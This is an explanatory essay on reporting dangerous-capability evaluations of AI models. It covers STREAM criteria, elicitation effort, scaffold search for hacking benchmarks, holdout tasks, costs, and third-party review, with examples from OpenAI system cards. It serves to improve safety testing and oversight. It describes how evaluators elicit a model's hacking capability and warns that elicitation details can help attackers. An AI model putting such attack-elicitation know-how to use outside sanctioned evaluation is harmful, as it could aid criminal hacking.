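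For STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. Under these criteria, developers should explain the threat they have in mind, state which results would show a capability or rule it out, and describe the model version, active safeguards and elicitation techniques. They should also give the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under alternative test conditions. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a test that elicited the model's capabilities poorly.

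The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most explicit guidance on reporting failed attempts. It tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. Elicitation gets little attention elsewhere in the literature. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sorts 730 items from publications on evaluation into themes, and only 7 items concern prompting and elicitation.

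### What developers have reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM. None gave full details of elicitation, and none stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

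In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Each comparison tested the two models in the same way, but only the harder version showed o3's improvement over o1.

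OpenAI had adopted the harder version by July, when it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The card also gives the cutoffs for OpenAI's biology tests and shows how scores change with reasoning effort. For one hacking benchmark, it reports that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges and scored single attempts over three runs. These are improvements on the 2025 reports, but a curve for reasoning effort doesn't show how hard anyone searched for a better scaffold.

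To rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI gave its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a research scaffold that could follow many lines of attack in parallel. The model worked on widely used software for days at a time but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the two smaller models in the family were also below Critical, because they had done worse than Sol on simpler tests. This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of score, using an intensive search on the strongest model and a common test to compare the others with it. As with GPT-6 Sol, the comparison assumes that the common scaffold limits the models equally.

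OpenAI reported using high levels of compute in that test, but gave no token budget or total hours. Two months later, it reported the scaffold, the reasoning setting, the maximum number of subagents and the time each attack took for GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks. Readers need those details more for the earlier, negative result, because how much a negative result shows depends on how hard the evaluators tried.

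### A minimum report

A report on a threshold test should contain at least the following items, filled in here for the invented hacking test with search X.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumed actor | A criminal group with three programmers and $100,000, without the model's weights |
| Both scores | 42% standardised and 57% maximised, on the same 100 held-out tasks |
| Scaffolds | Name, exact version and settings of each |
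| Tools | Command line, common hacking software and web access |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts | One per task, with no hint about whether the answer is right |
| Reruns | Four per scaffold, with scores of 40% to 44% and 54% to 60% |
| Search effort | 20 scaffolds in 80 hours, with the limit set in advance |
| Curve | 47% after 20 hours, 52% after 40 and 57% after 80 |

The assumed actor should come first because it determines whether the rest is adequate. Eighty hours of search might be enough to show what a lone amateur could do, but it would be weak evidence of what a state hacking unit could do.

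Exact versions matter because scaffolds change quickly. Liu and Han report that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, and their experiments with Claude Code ran on versions from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. They recommend reporting any difference between scaffolds alongside the results of a rerun. In the invented case, one of the four runs in the best scaffold exactly reached the 60% cutoff. An evaluator who ran the test only once could have reported that the model reached the cutoff or that it was 6 points short, depending on the run.

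Many existing tests have too few tasks to hold some out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score. CyBench has 40 exercises, so that would be 8 to 12 of them, each worth at least 8 points. A single lucky success could use up the whole margin in the example, so evaluators would have to write more tasks before they could report a useful maximised score.

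### Cost, trade secrets and help for attackers

Most of the cost comes from the search. In the invented case, trying 20 scaffolds once each on 300 tasks takes 6,000 runs. Scoring the common scaffold, the best one and the two saved from earlier in the search takes another 1,600. At $10 a run, AISI's average for long hacking tasks, the total is $76,000 before salaries, of which the standardised score accounts for $4,000. A developer that already searches for a maximum can therefore add a standardised score cheaply. An academic group that runs one common scaffold would find it much harder to add a maximised score.

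This suggests that developers and government institutes should do the expensive searches, while smaller groups compare models in common scaffolds. Coding comparisons can be cheap: the 1,800 attempts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment cost $216. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that a better choice of tasks and benchmarks could cut the cost of ranking models on varied agent tasks by up to 83%, though that saving would not apply to a search for the best hacking scaffold.

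Writing the report need not take much extra work. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found omissions but no false statements in the papers it audited, and recommends that evaluation software record the details automatically. Software can log versions, budgets and reruns this way, but not the ideas that engineers considered and never tried.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because companies compete on their scaffolds as well as their models. But a company can publish a version number, a token budget and the hours spent searching without publishing any code. It can use an open-source scaffold for the standardised score, which involves no trade secrets. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce a maximised score from a private scaffold, so they would have to trust the company.

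Details of successful elicitation can also help attackers. The prompt that raised a hacking score from 42% to 57% might save a criminal group weeks of work. Attackers can learn from the curve alone that the effort would be worthwhile, though not what to build. The public report should leave out any prompts, code and transcripts behind the best results that would be useful in an attack.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report. The same arrangement could protect trade secrets. This is only a partial solution, because the public must then trust a reviewer who may have little time or depend on the developer for access. A reviewer who only reads the documents can confirm that the search took place but not that it was good enough. It would be better for the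 reviewer to run the best scaffold on new tasks and then spend a fixed period trying to beat it. If the reviewer gained 10 points in a week, the developer's 8-point margin would already be too small.
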